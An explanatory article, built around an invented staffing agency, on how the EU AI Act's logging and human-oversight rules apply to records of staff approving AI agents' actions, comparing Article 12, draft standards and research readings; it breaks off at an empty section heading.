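# Audit trails for human approval of AI actions and the traceability rules of the EU AI Act

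## What an approval record is and when the EU AI Act applies

An approval record is a stored entry that states who decided on an action proposed by an AI system, when they decided, and the result. The need for these records has grown with AI agents, which produce text and also carry out actions in other systems, such as sending a message or changing a record. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules on logging and human oversight for some of these agents and largely does not regulate the rest.

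The example from here on is an invented staffing agency in the EU with 60 employees. It supplies temporary workers to warehouses, clinics and offices. The agency has bought an AI agent that emails clients, issues credit notes (which cancel part of what a client owes on an invoice) and ranks job applicants. The agency's own rules require a member of staff to approve each action before it happens.

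In March the agency bills a warehouse client €8,640 for 288 hours at €30 an hour. The client writes back that 40 of those hours were never worked. The agent reads the complaint, then drafts and issues a credit note for €1,200. Six weeks later, the client's bookkeeper insists that someone at the agency promised a credit for 60 hours, or €1,800. The agency's owner has found signed timesheets for all 288 hours and wants to know why the client was given any credit.

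The system log holds the events that an AI system automatically records about its own operation. Here it shows that at 14:02 the agent called the accounting software's credit-note function with an invoice number and an amount of €1,200, and that the software returned a success code. The entry is accurate, but it doesn't resolve either complaint because it doesn't show whether a person saw the draft, whether she had the timesheets in front of her, whether the agent had proposed €1,800 and she reduced it, or whether her job allowed her to approve that sum. Even a user name in the log can mislead. Agents often work through a shared account or the login of whoever set them up, so the name may show whose permissions the agent used but not who approved the action.

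An approval record would fill the gap by showing that the finance manager accepted a credit of €1,200 at 13:58, without changes, after opening the client's email but not the timesheets. But it would not prove that the agent then did what she had accepted. To have an audit trail, the agency needs to give the log line and the approval record a common reference number, so that an outsider can match the decision at 13:58 to the call at 14:02.

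Several groups may ask to see that trail. The client wants to know whether the agency stands behind the credit, and an insurer wants to know whether a person checked the agent's action before the money moved. Regulators need evidence that a firm carries out the oversight it describes on paper. Job applicants have more at stake than any of these groups and usually less information. The *AI Act* overview page of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives hiring as an example of a decision where people often cannot find out why an AI system reached its result, which makes unfair treatment hard to assess. An approval record identifies a person who can answer for the decision to the applicant or a court, though it does not explain the system's reasoning.

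### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority for a non-private purpose. The agency bought its agent from a software vendor, so the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer, at least at first. If the agency had commissioned the agent for itself and run it under its own name, it would hold both roles.

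The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how these rules classify systems. The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. It took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final text by the end of 2026, as the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports, but there was still no sign of one in early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, expects the authorities that enforce the Act to start from the Commission's reading, so a firm that departs from it needs to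 record its reasons.

Some office automation is not an AI system under the Act, so the Act's risk categories do not apply to it. The definition requires a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. An agent that reads a complaint and works out what to credit meets this requirement, but a script that credits every disputed invoice below €50 probably does not, because it follows a fixed rule.

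The Act's strictest requirements, including automatic logging and human oversight, apply to high-risk AI systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1) and Annex I, a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that has its own EU safety laws, such as a medical device, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Under Article 6(2) and Annex III, a system can be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission treats this list as exhaustive, so a system used in one of these areas for an unlisted purpose is not high-risk under Annex III.

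Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind according to the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Human review does not change that purpose. The Commission says human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The type and degree of human involvement can help a provider show that a system's task is merely procedural or preparatory, but a vendor cannot take a ranking tool out of the high-risk class by adding an "approve" button or keeping flawless approval records. The Act requires human oversight of systems that are already in the class.

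### Ranking applicants, sending emails, issuing credit notes

Ranking job applicants is one of the clearest cases in Annex III. Point 4(a) covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for companies, gives an example much like the agency's, in which employment agencies use a tool to match candidates to vacancies and caseworkers may rely on it heavily to get through large numbers of applications. The draft answer is that the tool is high-risk and cannot benefit from any exemption. The answer is the same for a ranking tool whose users keep full discretion to override it, because the scores remain a primary input to the decision. The European Commission considers it sufficient that the evaluation "appreciably influences" the decision, for instance by producing the shortlist.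 Point 4(a) also covers the selection of freelancers, so the tool would still be covered if the agency placed people as contractors.

There is an exemption, in Article 6(3), for systems that fall under Annex III but do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates.
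- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by tidying the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption, and the Commission wants them to read the conditions narrowly. They must document the assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Providers must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission tried to abolish this step for exempted systems, but Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, kept it in a simpler form, according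 to the law firm Cooley (2026).

An applicant ranking does not qualify for the exemption. In the European Commission's reading, scoring or ranking goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and a tool that evaluates a specific case does more than prepare for someone else's assessment. The exemption is also never available to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from EU data-protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it need not involve prediction or judgement. Ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do a job plainly is profiling, so the exemption is unavailable however small the tool's task is.

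Some of the work around the ranking can be exempt. The AI Act Service Desk's examples include emails that acknowledge an application, interview scheduling, checks of a professional licence against an official register, and a tool that organises incoming CVs into a searchable database. These tools describe or transfer information about applicants without evaluating it. Converting CVs into a common format is also exempt, but scoring applicants' suitability is not.

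The agency's client emails and credit notes do not need the exemption, because they do not fall under Annex III in the first place. No listed use covers ordinary correspondence with business customers or the correction of invoices. The word "credit" might suggest point 5(b), on systems that assess creditworthiness, but a credit note for 40 hours corrects a bill and does not assess whether anyone can pay. Even a genuine credit check would fall outside that point if the client were a company, since the use case concerns natural persons. (A check on a sole trader that looked into the trader's personal finances would be another matter.)

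The Act's high-risk logging duty therefore does not cover the disputed credit note. Where the duty applies, it requires logs to identify the reviewer only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Any reason for the agency to keep proof of who agreed to the €1,200 has to come from its contracts, its bookkeeping and its interest in winning such disputes.

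That conclusion needs one qualification, because the agency bought a single agent for all three jobs. The European Commission treats linked AI components, expressly including agentic systems, as one system when their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This is meant to stop vendors from splitting a high-risk tool into modules that each look harmless. A function is not part of the high-risk system if it is genuinely separable, goes into service independently and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Issuing credit notes meets the third condition because it contributes nothing to the choice of applicants, but whether it meets the other two depends on how the vendor and the agency have set up the agent. If one agent with one memory and one configuration handles everything, it will be awkward to argue that the invoicing function went into service independently of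 the ranking function. Separate installations with separate permissions and logs would make that argument much easier.

The separation can also break down later. Suppose the agent records which temporary worker missed the shift whenever it issues a credit note, and then uses those records to rank people for the next job. The credit-note function then helps evaluate people. That would make it part of the ranking covered by point 4(a), or bring it under point 4(b), which covers systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour. The AI Act Service Desk describes a similar shift scheduler, which ranks workers on punctuality, no-shows and customer ratings, and the draft classes it as high-risk without an exemption. A staffing agency could create such a link in an afternoon without anyone involved seeing it as a legal decision.

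### How a deployer becomes a provider

Providers of high-risk systems carry many more duties than deployers, and a deployer can turn into a provider without meaning to. Article 25(1) sets out three ways in which this happens, as the European Commission summarises them:

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The agency would do this if it offered the vendor's ranking tool to clients as its own branded matching service, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
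- The deployer makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- The deployer changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A small firm is most likely to become a provider by changing a system's intended purpose. If the agency had bought a general office assistant and a recruiter had then written instructions for it to score CVs, who counts as the provider would depend on the vendor's instructions, contracts and advertising. If these clearly and consistently ruled out recruitment, the agency would have changed the intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. If the vendor presented the assistant as suitable for almost any use, the Commission's draft would deem its purpose to include high-risk uses, particularly feasible and foreseeable ones, and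 the vendor would have been the provider of a high-risk system all along. A vendor whose sales examples show the assistant screening applicants cannot avoid this by excluding recruitment in its terms of service.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and changed these consequences somewhat. Under the new wording of Article 25(2), the original provider is no longer considered the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. For the agency, the same exclusion that makes it the provider therefore also removes its claim to the vendor's help. Anyone who wants to use a general-purpose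 agent on job applications has reason to read the vendor's exclusions first. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may soften or complicate these consequences.

### Application dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the classification rules, the technical requirements for high-risk systems (including logging and human oversight) and the duties of providers and deployers. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as the agency's ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Many web pages still give the old date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk duties.

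Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, and were still working on the rest. Firms therefore have no harmonised standard on logging or human oversight yet.

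| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions, and the duty to support staff's AI literacy (since reworded) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
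| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start may be exempt from them. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to the operators of such systems only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. The prohibitions apply regardless. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, the cut-off applies by type and model. If the vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a ranking tool in October 2027, the agency can install another copy of the same model in 2029, and neither takes on the high-risk duties as long as the design has stayed the same. This makes sense for a machine that leaves the factory in a fixed form, but it is harder to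 apply to an agent whose vendor may replace the underlying language model several times a year. Recital 39 does not set a threshold for when a change becomes significant. An agency that relies on this rule would be wise to ask its vendor for a history of design changes.

Two summaries of the new law misstate the deadline for public authorities. Cooley's table of extended deadlines lists high-risk systems for public authorities, with 2 August 2026 as the old date and 2 August 2030 as the new one. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) applies the 2030 date to "any type of AI system" intended for public authorities. The Official Journal supports neither version. The 2030 date covers only high-risk systems, and it is not new, since the European Commission's draft quotes it as part of the Act before the amendment. It appears in Article 111(2), the paragraph on systems already on the market, in a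 sentence that opens with "In any case". Read in that context, it narrows the exemption for older systems. A private firm can keep using an unchanged ranking tool from 2027 indefinitely, whereas a public employment office with the same tool has to bring it into line by August 2030. The article that sets the general dates makes no exception for public authorities, so a new Annex III system that a ministry buys in 2028 has to comply from the start.

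Several parts of the Act already bind the agency or its vendor. The prohibitions rule out, for example, an add-on that infers workers' emotions during video calls. The transparency duties affect the client emails, because people who correspond directly with the agent should be told that they are dealing with an AI system. It is less clear whether this also applies to an email that an employee has read and approved before it is sent.

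The amended Article 4 still requires providers and deployers to take measures that support the AI literacy of their staff, including approvers. These measures must take into account what each person knows and the setting in which they use the system, but they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy. Cooley describes the duty as having shifted towards the Commission and the member states, whose job is now to "support and facilitate", but that job does not replace the duty on providers and deployers. At the agency, the finance manager who signs off credit notes and the recruiters who sign off rankings should therefore already be getting some training in what the agent does, a year before the high-risk rules apply to the ranking tool.

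## What the Act requires a high-risk system to log

Article 12 of the AI Act, on record-keeping, has three paragraphs. The first two apply to every high-risk system, including a ranking tool like the agency's once the high-risk rules cover it. The third applies only to remote biometric identification, and it is the only one that mentions the people who check a system's results. The Act does not require every high-risk log to name the approver, although vendors and researchers often treat the three paragraphs as one rule and conclude that it does.

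### Article 12, paragraph by paragraph

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, paragraph 1 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The Act does not define "event". A spreadsheet in which a recruiter types her decisions every Friday may be a very useful record, but it does not help meet this requirement because the system did not create it.

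Paragraph 2 narrows down which events matter. The log has to make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose, so it must be able to capture events relevant to:

- spotting situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's post-market monitoring under Article 72
- the deployer's monitoring of the system's operation under Article 26(5).

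"Risk" here is a term the Act takes from EU product-safety law. It means a potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, in normal or foreseeable use. For a ranking tool, the most obvious right at stake is non-discrimination. If an update starts to push applicants with career breaks to the bottom of every list, the log should contain enough to reveal it, including at least the update's date and the scores before and after. The log also needs version numbers so that a reader can find any substantial modification. The annotated *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

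Post-market monitoring requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data after the sale, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Some of that data may come from deployers. Under Article 26(5), the agency, as a deployer, must also monitor how the tool operates, following the vendor's instructions, and report any risk or serious incident it finds.

Paragraph 2 does not list any fields to log, not even timestamps, inputs, outputs or user names. The provider has to work out from the purposes which fields its system needs. Some are unavoidable in practice, since a log without times can't be used to trace anything.

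Paragraph 3 does contain a list. For the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, the log must show at least:

- when each use of the system began and ended
- the reference database against which the system checked the input data
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the results.

### Why the reviewer's name is a biometric rule

Point 1(a) of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, such as a police system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist, but not a door that only checks whether a face matches the photo on the holder's badge. The last item on the list, Article 12(3)(d), refers to Article 14(5), which normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The log includes their names to show that they did so. The agency's ranking tool falls under point 4(a), so the Act requires neither the double check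 nor the names.

The structure of the article supports this reading, because item (d) would add nothing if paragraph 2 already required every high-risk system to log its reviewers. Elsewhere, the Act is explicit when it requires people to be identified. For example, the guide to logs from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), points out that Annex IV, on technical documentation, requires test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

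That argument has a limit, because the words "at a minimum" in paragraph 3 set the least that biometric systems must log and do not restrict what paragraph 2 may require of other systems. After studying its product's risks, a provider might decide that it can detect some of them only by logging who reviewed what. Article 12 would support that decision, but it does not require every provider to log this information.

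Three recent publications go further than the text:

- *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes how a company installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that traces calls to language models. The study correctly notes that Article 12(3)(d) concerns only certain high-risk systems, but it still counts the missing names of reviewers as a gap in the company's compliance, because the tool tracks usage by customer organisation and not by individual.
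- *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated compliance checks, treats an operator ID as a mandatory log field under Articles 12 and 19, along with a system ID, a timestamp, an input reference, the output and risk flags. Neither article contains that list.
- A vendor's article, Security Boulevard's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), includes "human review events" in the data that Article 12 supposedly requires for high-risk systems. This is a milder claim, since a system can log a review without naming the reviewer, but the article is also selling a product that captures such events.

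Logging too much can create privacy problems. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* would have to change its authentication and logging architecture to close the supposed gap, and the study warns that this could conflict with data privacy. Article 12(3)(d) does not require the change unless the company's product identifies people at a distance. An employer also needs a legal basis under data-protection law to record what named staff do, and Article 12(3)(d) cannot provide one where it does not apply.

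### What the provider builds and what the deployer can read

Article 12 sets a requirement for the system, so the provider has to meet it. The agency does not have to build logging into a tool it bought unless the agency becomes the provider.

Article 13(3)(f) requires the provider's instructions for use to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms in the system that let deployers properly collect, store and interpret the logs. Help with interpretation matters most to a small firm. If the ranking tool writes "status 3" next to an application, the recruiter needs to know whether the applicant scored badly or the tool could not open the CV. The instructions should explain that code, where the log is stored, how to export it and which events it leaves out.

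The provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26(6)) must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control. If the vendor runs the ranking tool on its own servers and shows the agency only a dashboard, most of the log is probably under the vendor's control. The agency would have little to keep, but it would still have to monitor the tool. It makes sense to settle export rights in the contract before there is a dispute, because Article 13(3)(f) entitles the agency to a description of the logging mechanisms, but not clearly to a copy of everything the vendor stores.

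The set-up also determines whether the system can log an approval. If the recruiter accepts a shortlist by clicking a button in the vendor's tool, the tool can log the click, but if she copies the top five names into an email to the client, the vendor's system has no event to record. The vendor's logging under Article 12 can't capture that approval, so the agency needs its own record of the decision.

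### The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1

Providers that want to know which events to log will look to two technical standards, neither of which is final yet. The European one is prEN 18229-1 ("pr" marks a draft), from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC. The catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists 28 May 2026 as the opening date of the enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, and 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

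That date could move. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft AI standard skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If the two bodies use this route for the logging draft, a mistake reported during the enquiry could still appear in the first edition.

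Publishing a standard would not by itself give providers a presumption of compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether a published standard accurately reflects the Act, and only then submits it for citation in the Official Journal.

A note in the draft gives the clearest definition so far of what Article 12 means by traceability. CEN describes it as the ability to reconstruct from the automatic logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition covers tracing the system, which is separate from tracing the approver's decision. The note doesn't mention that decision, or the applicant or client who might want to know about it.

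The second fact could still require the log to record human involvement. A vendor might state in its instructions that the ranking tool only supports recruiters, who must review each shortlist before it goes to a client. If the tool can also send shortlists to clients directly, an authority would need to see whether it ever did so without a review. The log would then have to show that a review took place, but it wouldn't have to name the reviewer.

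The draft also sets levels of traceability. The provider must answer a table of questions about the hazardous situations it has identified, and the answers determine which extra requirements apply. The first question is whether any of the possible harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must ensure that logs last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected is unaware of it, so a job applicant excluded by a biased ranking is harmed even if she is told only that she was rejected. The draft leaves the initial judgement about irreversibility to the provider. A provider that treats a lost job opportunity as irreversible would face stricter logging requirements than one that assumes the applicant can apply again.

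The draft's examples of events are mostly technical: changes in sensor readings and other inputs, accuracy, computing load, security status, and data quality. But its definition of an event also covers an expected change that does not occur. So if a provider designs its tool to wait for a recruiter's confirmation, a confirmation that never arrives could count as an event. Recording this would help human oversight, because a missing review is usually harder to find in a log than a bad one.

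The contents lists from CEN and DIN, the German standards institute, both put the draft's clause on the people involved in a review in the part on remote biometric identification. The clause is 5.6.5 in CEN's list and 5.6.4 in DIN's edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The drafters thus followed the structure of Article 12 and did not turn item (d) into a general rule.

The 2026 version of Part 1 covers only logging, and neither contents list includes a chapter on oversight. Older descriptions of the draft can mislead on this point. AESIA's guide of December 2025 gives its title as "Logging, transparency and human oversight", and Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* also describes it as covering oversight.

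### The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970

The other standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging worldwide and is closer to completion. On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had just reached the final-draft stage. The project page for DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the European version as "FprEN", the code for a final draft. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical foundations, while the European one fits them into the AI Act's framework and maps its own clauses to the Act's requirements.

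The European draft, prEN 18229-1, lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which means that some or all of the international standard's content becomes a requirement of the European one wherever the text refers to it. A provider that follows the draft may therefore also have to follow parts of ISO/IEC 24970.

This matters because the international standard covers human involvement in more detail. The November 2025 draft, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, sorts the triggers for a log entry into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operation includes software errors and user requests, and automated monitoring includes attacks and drift in the model's behaviour. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, describes the human-oversight category as interventions by users or operators. At the agency, a recruiter would trigger a human-oversight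 entry by moving an applicant from 12th place to 3rd or by stopping a ranking run.

The draft's other examples of log entries include a "user override event" and decisions that a system takes with a person in the loop, such as approving a transaction. The technical documentation must specify any interaction with human controllers.

None of this creates a general duty to name the approver. The draft uses "shall" for requirements and "can", which expresses a possibility in standards language, for its examples of log content. One requirement is that providers select the events to log based on risk. An entry can include a source identifier, which might point to a user or to a software component. VDE lists user IDs among the information to log only "where privacy permits". The final draft may differ from the November 2025 version in these details.

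The international draft also allows log entries that users or auditors enter manually, while Article 12 covers only automatic recording. A recruiter's note on why she moved an applicant up could be part of a log under ISO/IEC 24970 without counting towards the provider's duty under the Act.

### AESIA's guide to logs

Until the standards are ready, the most detailed official guidance is guide no. 12 from Spain's AESIA. It grew out of the country's pilot scheme for testing AI systems under supervision. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it once lawmakers had approved the Digital Omnibus.

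The guide starts from the provider's risk assessment. For each measure adopted against a risk, the provider should decide whether it needs a log entry as evidence of some event, and document the decision. It should then define the entry's purpose and scope, choose the fields and put someone in charge. This method suits Article 12(2) better than a fixed list of fields because it ties every entry to a reason. It also gives providers a reason to log human review. If a vendor relies on recruiters to catch discriminatory rankings, their review is a measure against a risk, so the vendor has to consider how anyone will know that it took place.

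AESIA also offers a long list of common fields, including a unique identifier, the time of each action, the model version and settings, the input data and its source, the output, quality measures, alerts, and links to other records. The list also includes the identity of the user or system that logged the event. The guide presents these as typical fields to choose from after the assessment.

Its example of a system for promoting employees is close to the agency's case, because both tools evaluate people for jobs. The sample record names the users who performed each action. AESIA's reasons for including them are full traceability and the early detection of discriminatory conduct. The record also holds the assessors' scores and comments, the resulting hiring or promotion decisions and the reasons for them. This is nearly a complete approval record, so a vendor or agency that wants to satisfy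 a cautious supervisor could reasonably copy it.

But AESIA describes its examples as illustrative, and it keeps the biometric rules in a separate section, where it quotes Article 12(3) and includes the two or more verifiers. It therefore recommends names in the promotion system and reports them as a legal minimum only in the biometric one. (Its biometric example is itself open to question. It is a system that recognises employees' faces to record attendance, whereas the guide quotes a definition of remote identification that requires people to take no active part. An employee who steps up to a terminal to clock in arguably does take part.)

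The guide's section on logs for human oversight deals with the monitoring duty in Article 26(5), using the example of a system that delivers insulin. The sample log records doses, glucose levels and alerts so that someone can notice a dangerous pattern and stop the device, but it has no field for the person who was monitoring it.

### Does Article 12 reach human decisions?

Researchers disagree about how far Article 12's logging requirement extends beyond the AI system itself. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives the broadest reading. It notes that current logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures arise between people and systems, such as when nobody is sure who should decide or a reviewer doesn't really review. The paper calls ordinary logs "conformance-insufficient"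 for high-risk work that people and AI systems share. It proposes a minimum format that would also record transfers of authority, the system's declared and actual role, oversight checkpoints, attempts to repair misunderstandings, signs of what an output is based on, and who owned the final decision.

Suppose the vendor sells the ranking tool as advisory, but the agency's recruiters forward its top five names unchanged 50 times in a row. In practice, the tool's ranking then determines which names go forward, but a log of inputs and scores would look normal.

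The argument is half convincing as a reading of Article 12. Whether recruiters ever change the ranking is relevant to the risk the tool presents, because if they never do, any bias in the scores reaches applicants unfiltered. A provider could reasonably conclude that Article 12(2)(a) requires its tool to log changes and acceptances. It is harder to read the Article as requiring a record of who owns the final decision. Paragraph 2 is about the functioning of the system, and who answers for a shortlist depends on the agency's job descriptions and chain of command, which the vendor's software may be unable to access. Item (d) of paragraph 3 also counts against any general duty to identify that person.

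The paper illustrates its format with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. The case shows why a firm might want a better record of what its system told a customer, but not what Article 12 requires, since it arose under Canadian law and did not concern a high-risk system under the Act.

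A narrower view comes from Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report that asks when a log can prove a particular fact. Janssen considers a bare log that shows which action took place, when, and whether the system permitted it. The report then tests this log against four yes-or-no questions:

- Did protected data leave a controlled environment?
- Could a human have intervened?
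- Did a barrier between two sources of information hold?
- Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it?

For each question, Janssen identifies what the answer depends on and checks whether the log contains it. For human intervention, the answer depends on whether someone had both the authority and enough time to stop the action, but the log shows only that the action ran. To answer the question, the record needs to label events with the relevant legal category and show how they relate to each other. At the agency, a log might show that a shortlist went to a clinic at 11:05 without establishing that a recruiter with the power to change it had it in front of her at 10:50.

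Janssen concludes that a bare log may satisfy "part of the recording duty" and still fail to support a finding of effective oversight. The report treats Article 14, on human oversight, as the stronger basis for demanding more. This reading fits the Act better than the ICML paper's claim, because Article 12 does not require legal labels or proof that a person could step in. The qualifier "part of" is important because a log that records only actions and permissions could also fall short of Article 12 itself, for instance by not revealing a change of model.

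The report's practical claim is still untested. Janssen plans an experiment in which three panels of experts answer the same questions, one using bare logs, one using logs that also trace where information came from, and one using fully labelled records. Janssen acknowledges that if the first panel did as well as the third, the theory would be false or trivial in that setting.

Janssen's argument also exposes a weakness in the technical advice in a Help Net Security article. The article recommends signing every agent action with a key that the agent does not hold and chaining the signatures together, and suggests that any implementation of these principles will satisfy the aim of Article 12. Signatures make a log tamper-evident, which is valuable in a dispute, but Article 12 does not mention them, and a signed log that records the wrong events would still fail paragraph 2.

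*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, takes a third position, that the Act prescribes outcomes, such as traceability and oversight, but not architectures. This is largely right. Paragraph 2 sets purposes and leaves the design to the provider, although paragraph 1 requires one technical feature, automatic recording. On this view, no format, including the ICML paper's, can be the only way to comply.

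However, Surapani and colleagues add in the same passage of their survey that reconstructing the authorization chain becomes a legal obligation for high-risk systems. They mean the line of delegated authority from the person who set the task, through the organisation and its agents, to the tool that carried out the action. Article 12 does not require this reconstruction. A log could show how a ranking tool functioned without revealing which manager had authorised the recruiter to use it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the survey's own statement that no regulation mandates the requirements it proposes, since the first of those is that every action should be attributable to a verified chain.

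The survey cites a 2026 poll by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all environments. If Article 12 required firms to do this, most of those running high-risk agents like these would need to rebuild their records before December 2027, which would be expensive for many.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models assess compliance with the Act, includes legal experts' comments on technical documentation. Under Article 12, the experts most often criticised the documentation for not providing for logs of the AI system's intermediate steps towards a decision. They raised missing human controls, such as stop buttons, under Article 14. A language model summarised the comments, so the pattern is only a rough guide, but it suggests that these experts also saw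 Article 12 mainly as a rule about recording what the machine does.

Article 12 is best read as covering human actions that form part of how the system functions, such as a recruiter changing a criterion, reordering a list or stopping a run. On this reading, it does not generally cover who made the final decision or why. The boundary will stay uncertain until a standard, the Commission or a court defines it more precisely, and overrides are the entries most likely to be disputed.

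### What the agency's ranking log must contain

No provision lists the fields that a system for ranking job applicants must log. The first five rows of the table follow from the purposes in Article 12(2), so a provider would need a good reason to leave any of them out.

| Entry in the ranking log | Status under Article 12 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time of each ranking and the vacancy concerned | Needed | Shows the sequence of events and whether the use fits the intended purpose |
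| Version of the system and model, with the settings and criteria | Needed | Reveals modifications and links a change in results to an update |
| Reference to the applications that the tool ranked | Needed | Lets the provider reproduce or check a result |
| Scores and the resulting order | Needed | Supports monitoring for errors and discrimination |
| Errors, unreadable CVs, warnings and interrupted runs | Needed | Alerts the provider and the agency to malfunctions |
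| Whether a recruiter accepted, changed or rejected the ranking | Depends on the system | Needed if the provider relies on this review to control a risk, or makes it part of the intended use |
| Name of the recruiter who approved the shortlist | Optional | Article 12(3)(d) covers only remote biometric identification |
| Documents she opened, her reasons and her authority to decide | Optional | These describe the human decision more than the functioning of the system |

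The log does not have to contain every CV in full. A stable reference to a stored file may serve the same purpose and spread less personal data, as long as the file stays available and unchanged for as long as someone may need to check the result.

Suppose an applicant for a receptionist's job at a clinic suspects discrimination. The required log entries might show that version 4.2 of the tool ranked 60 applications at 10:12 on 9 March 2028, gave her 38 points out of 100 and put her in 41st place. They might also show that two other CVs were unreadable. The vendor could use these entries to check whether the tool was working as designed, and an authority could compare her score with those of similar applicants. The entries would not show whether the recruiter looked at anyone below tenth place.

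*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its proposed format for signed records of how AI agents produced a result, such as a software change. The record must name an accountable owner, but naming reviewers is optional. For the agency, the owner might be the head of recruitment, who answers for the tool's use whether or not she saw a particular shortlist. If the record named only the owner, the applicant would know whom to contact but not who rejected her.

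If the agency wants the recruiter's name on record, it can keep the name in its own approval record without needing the vendor to add it to the system log. Before buying the tool, the agency should ask whether it creates a unique identifier for each ranking, one of the common fields on AESIA's list, and includes that identifier in exports. Matching thousands of shortlists to their approvals by time alone would be much harder.

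## What the Act requires of the people who oversee the system

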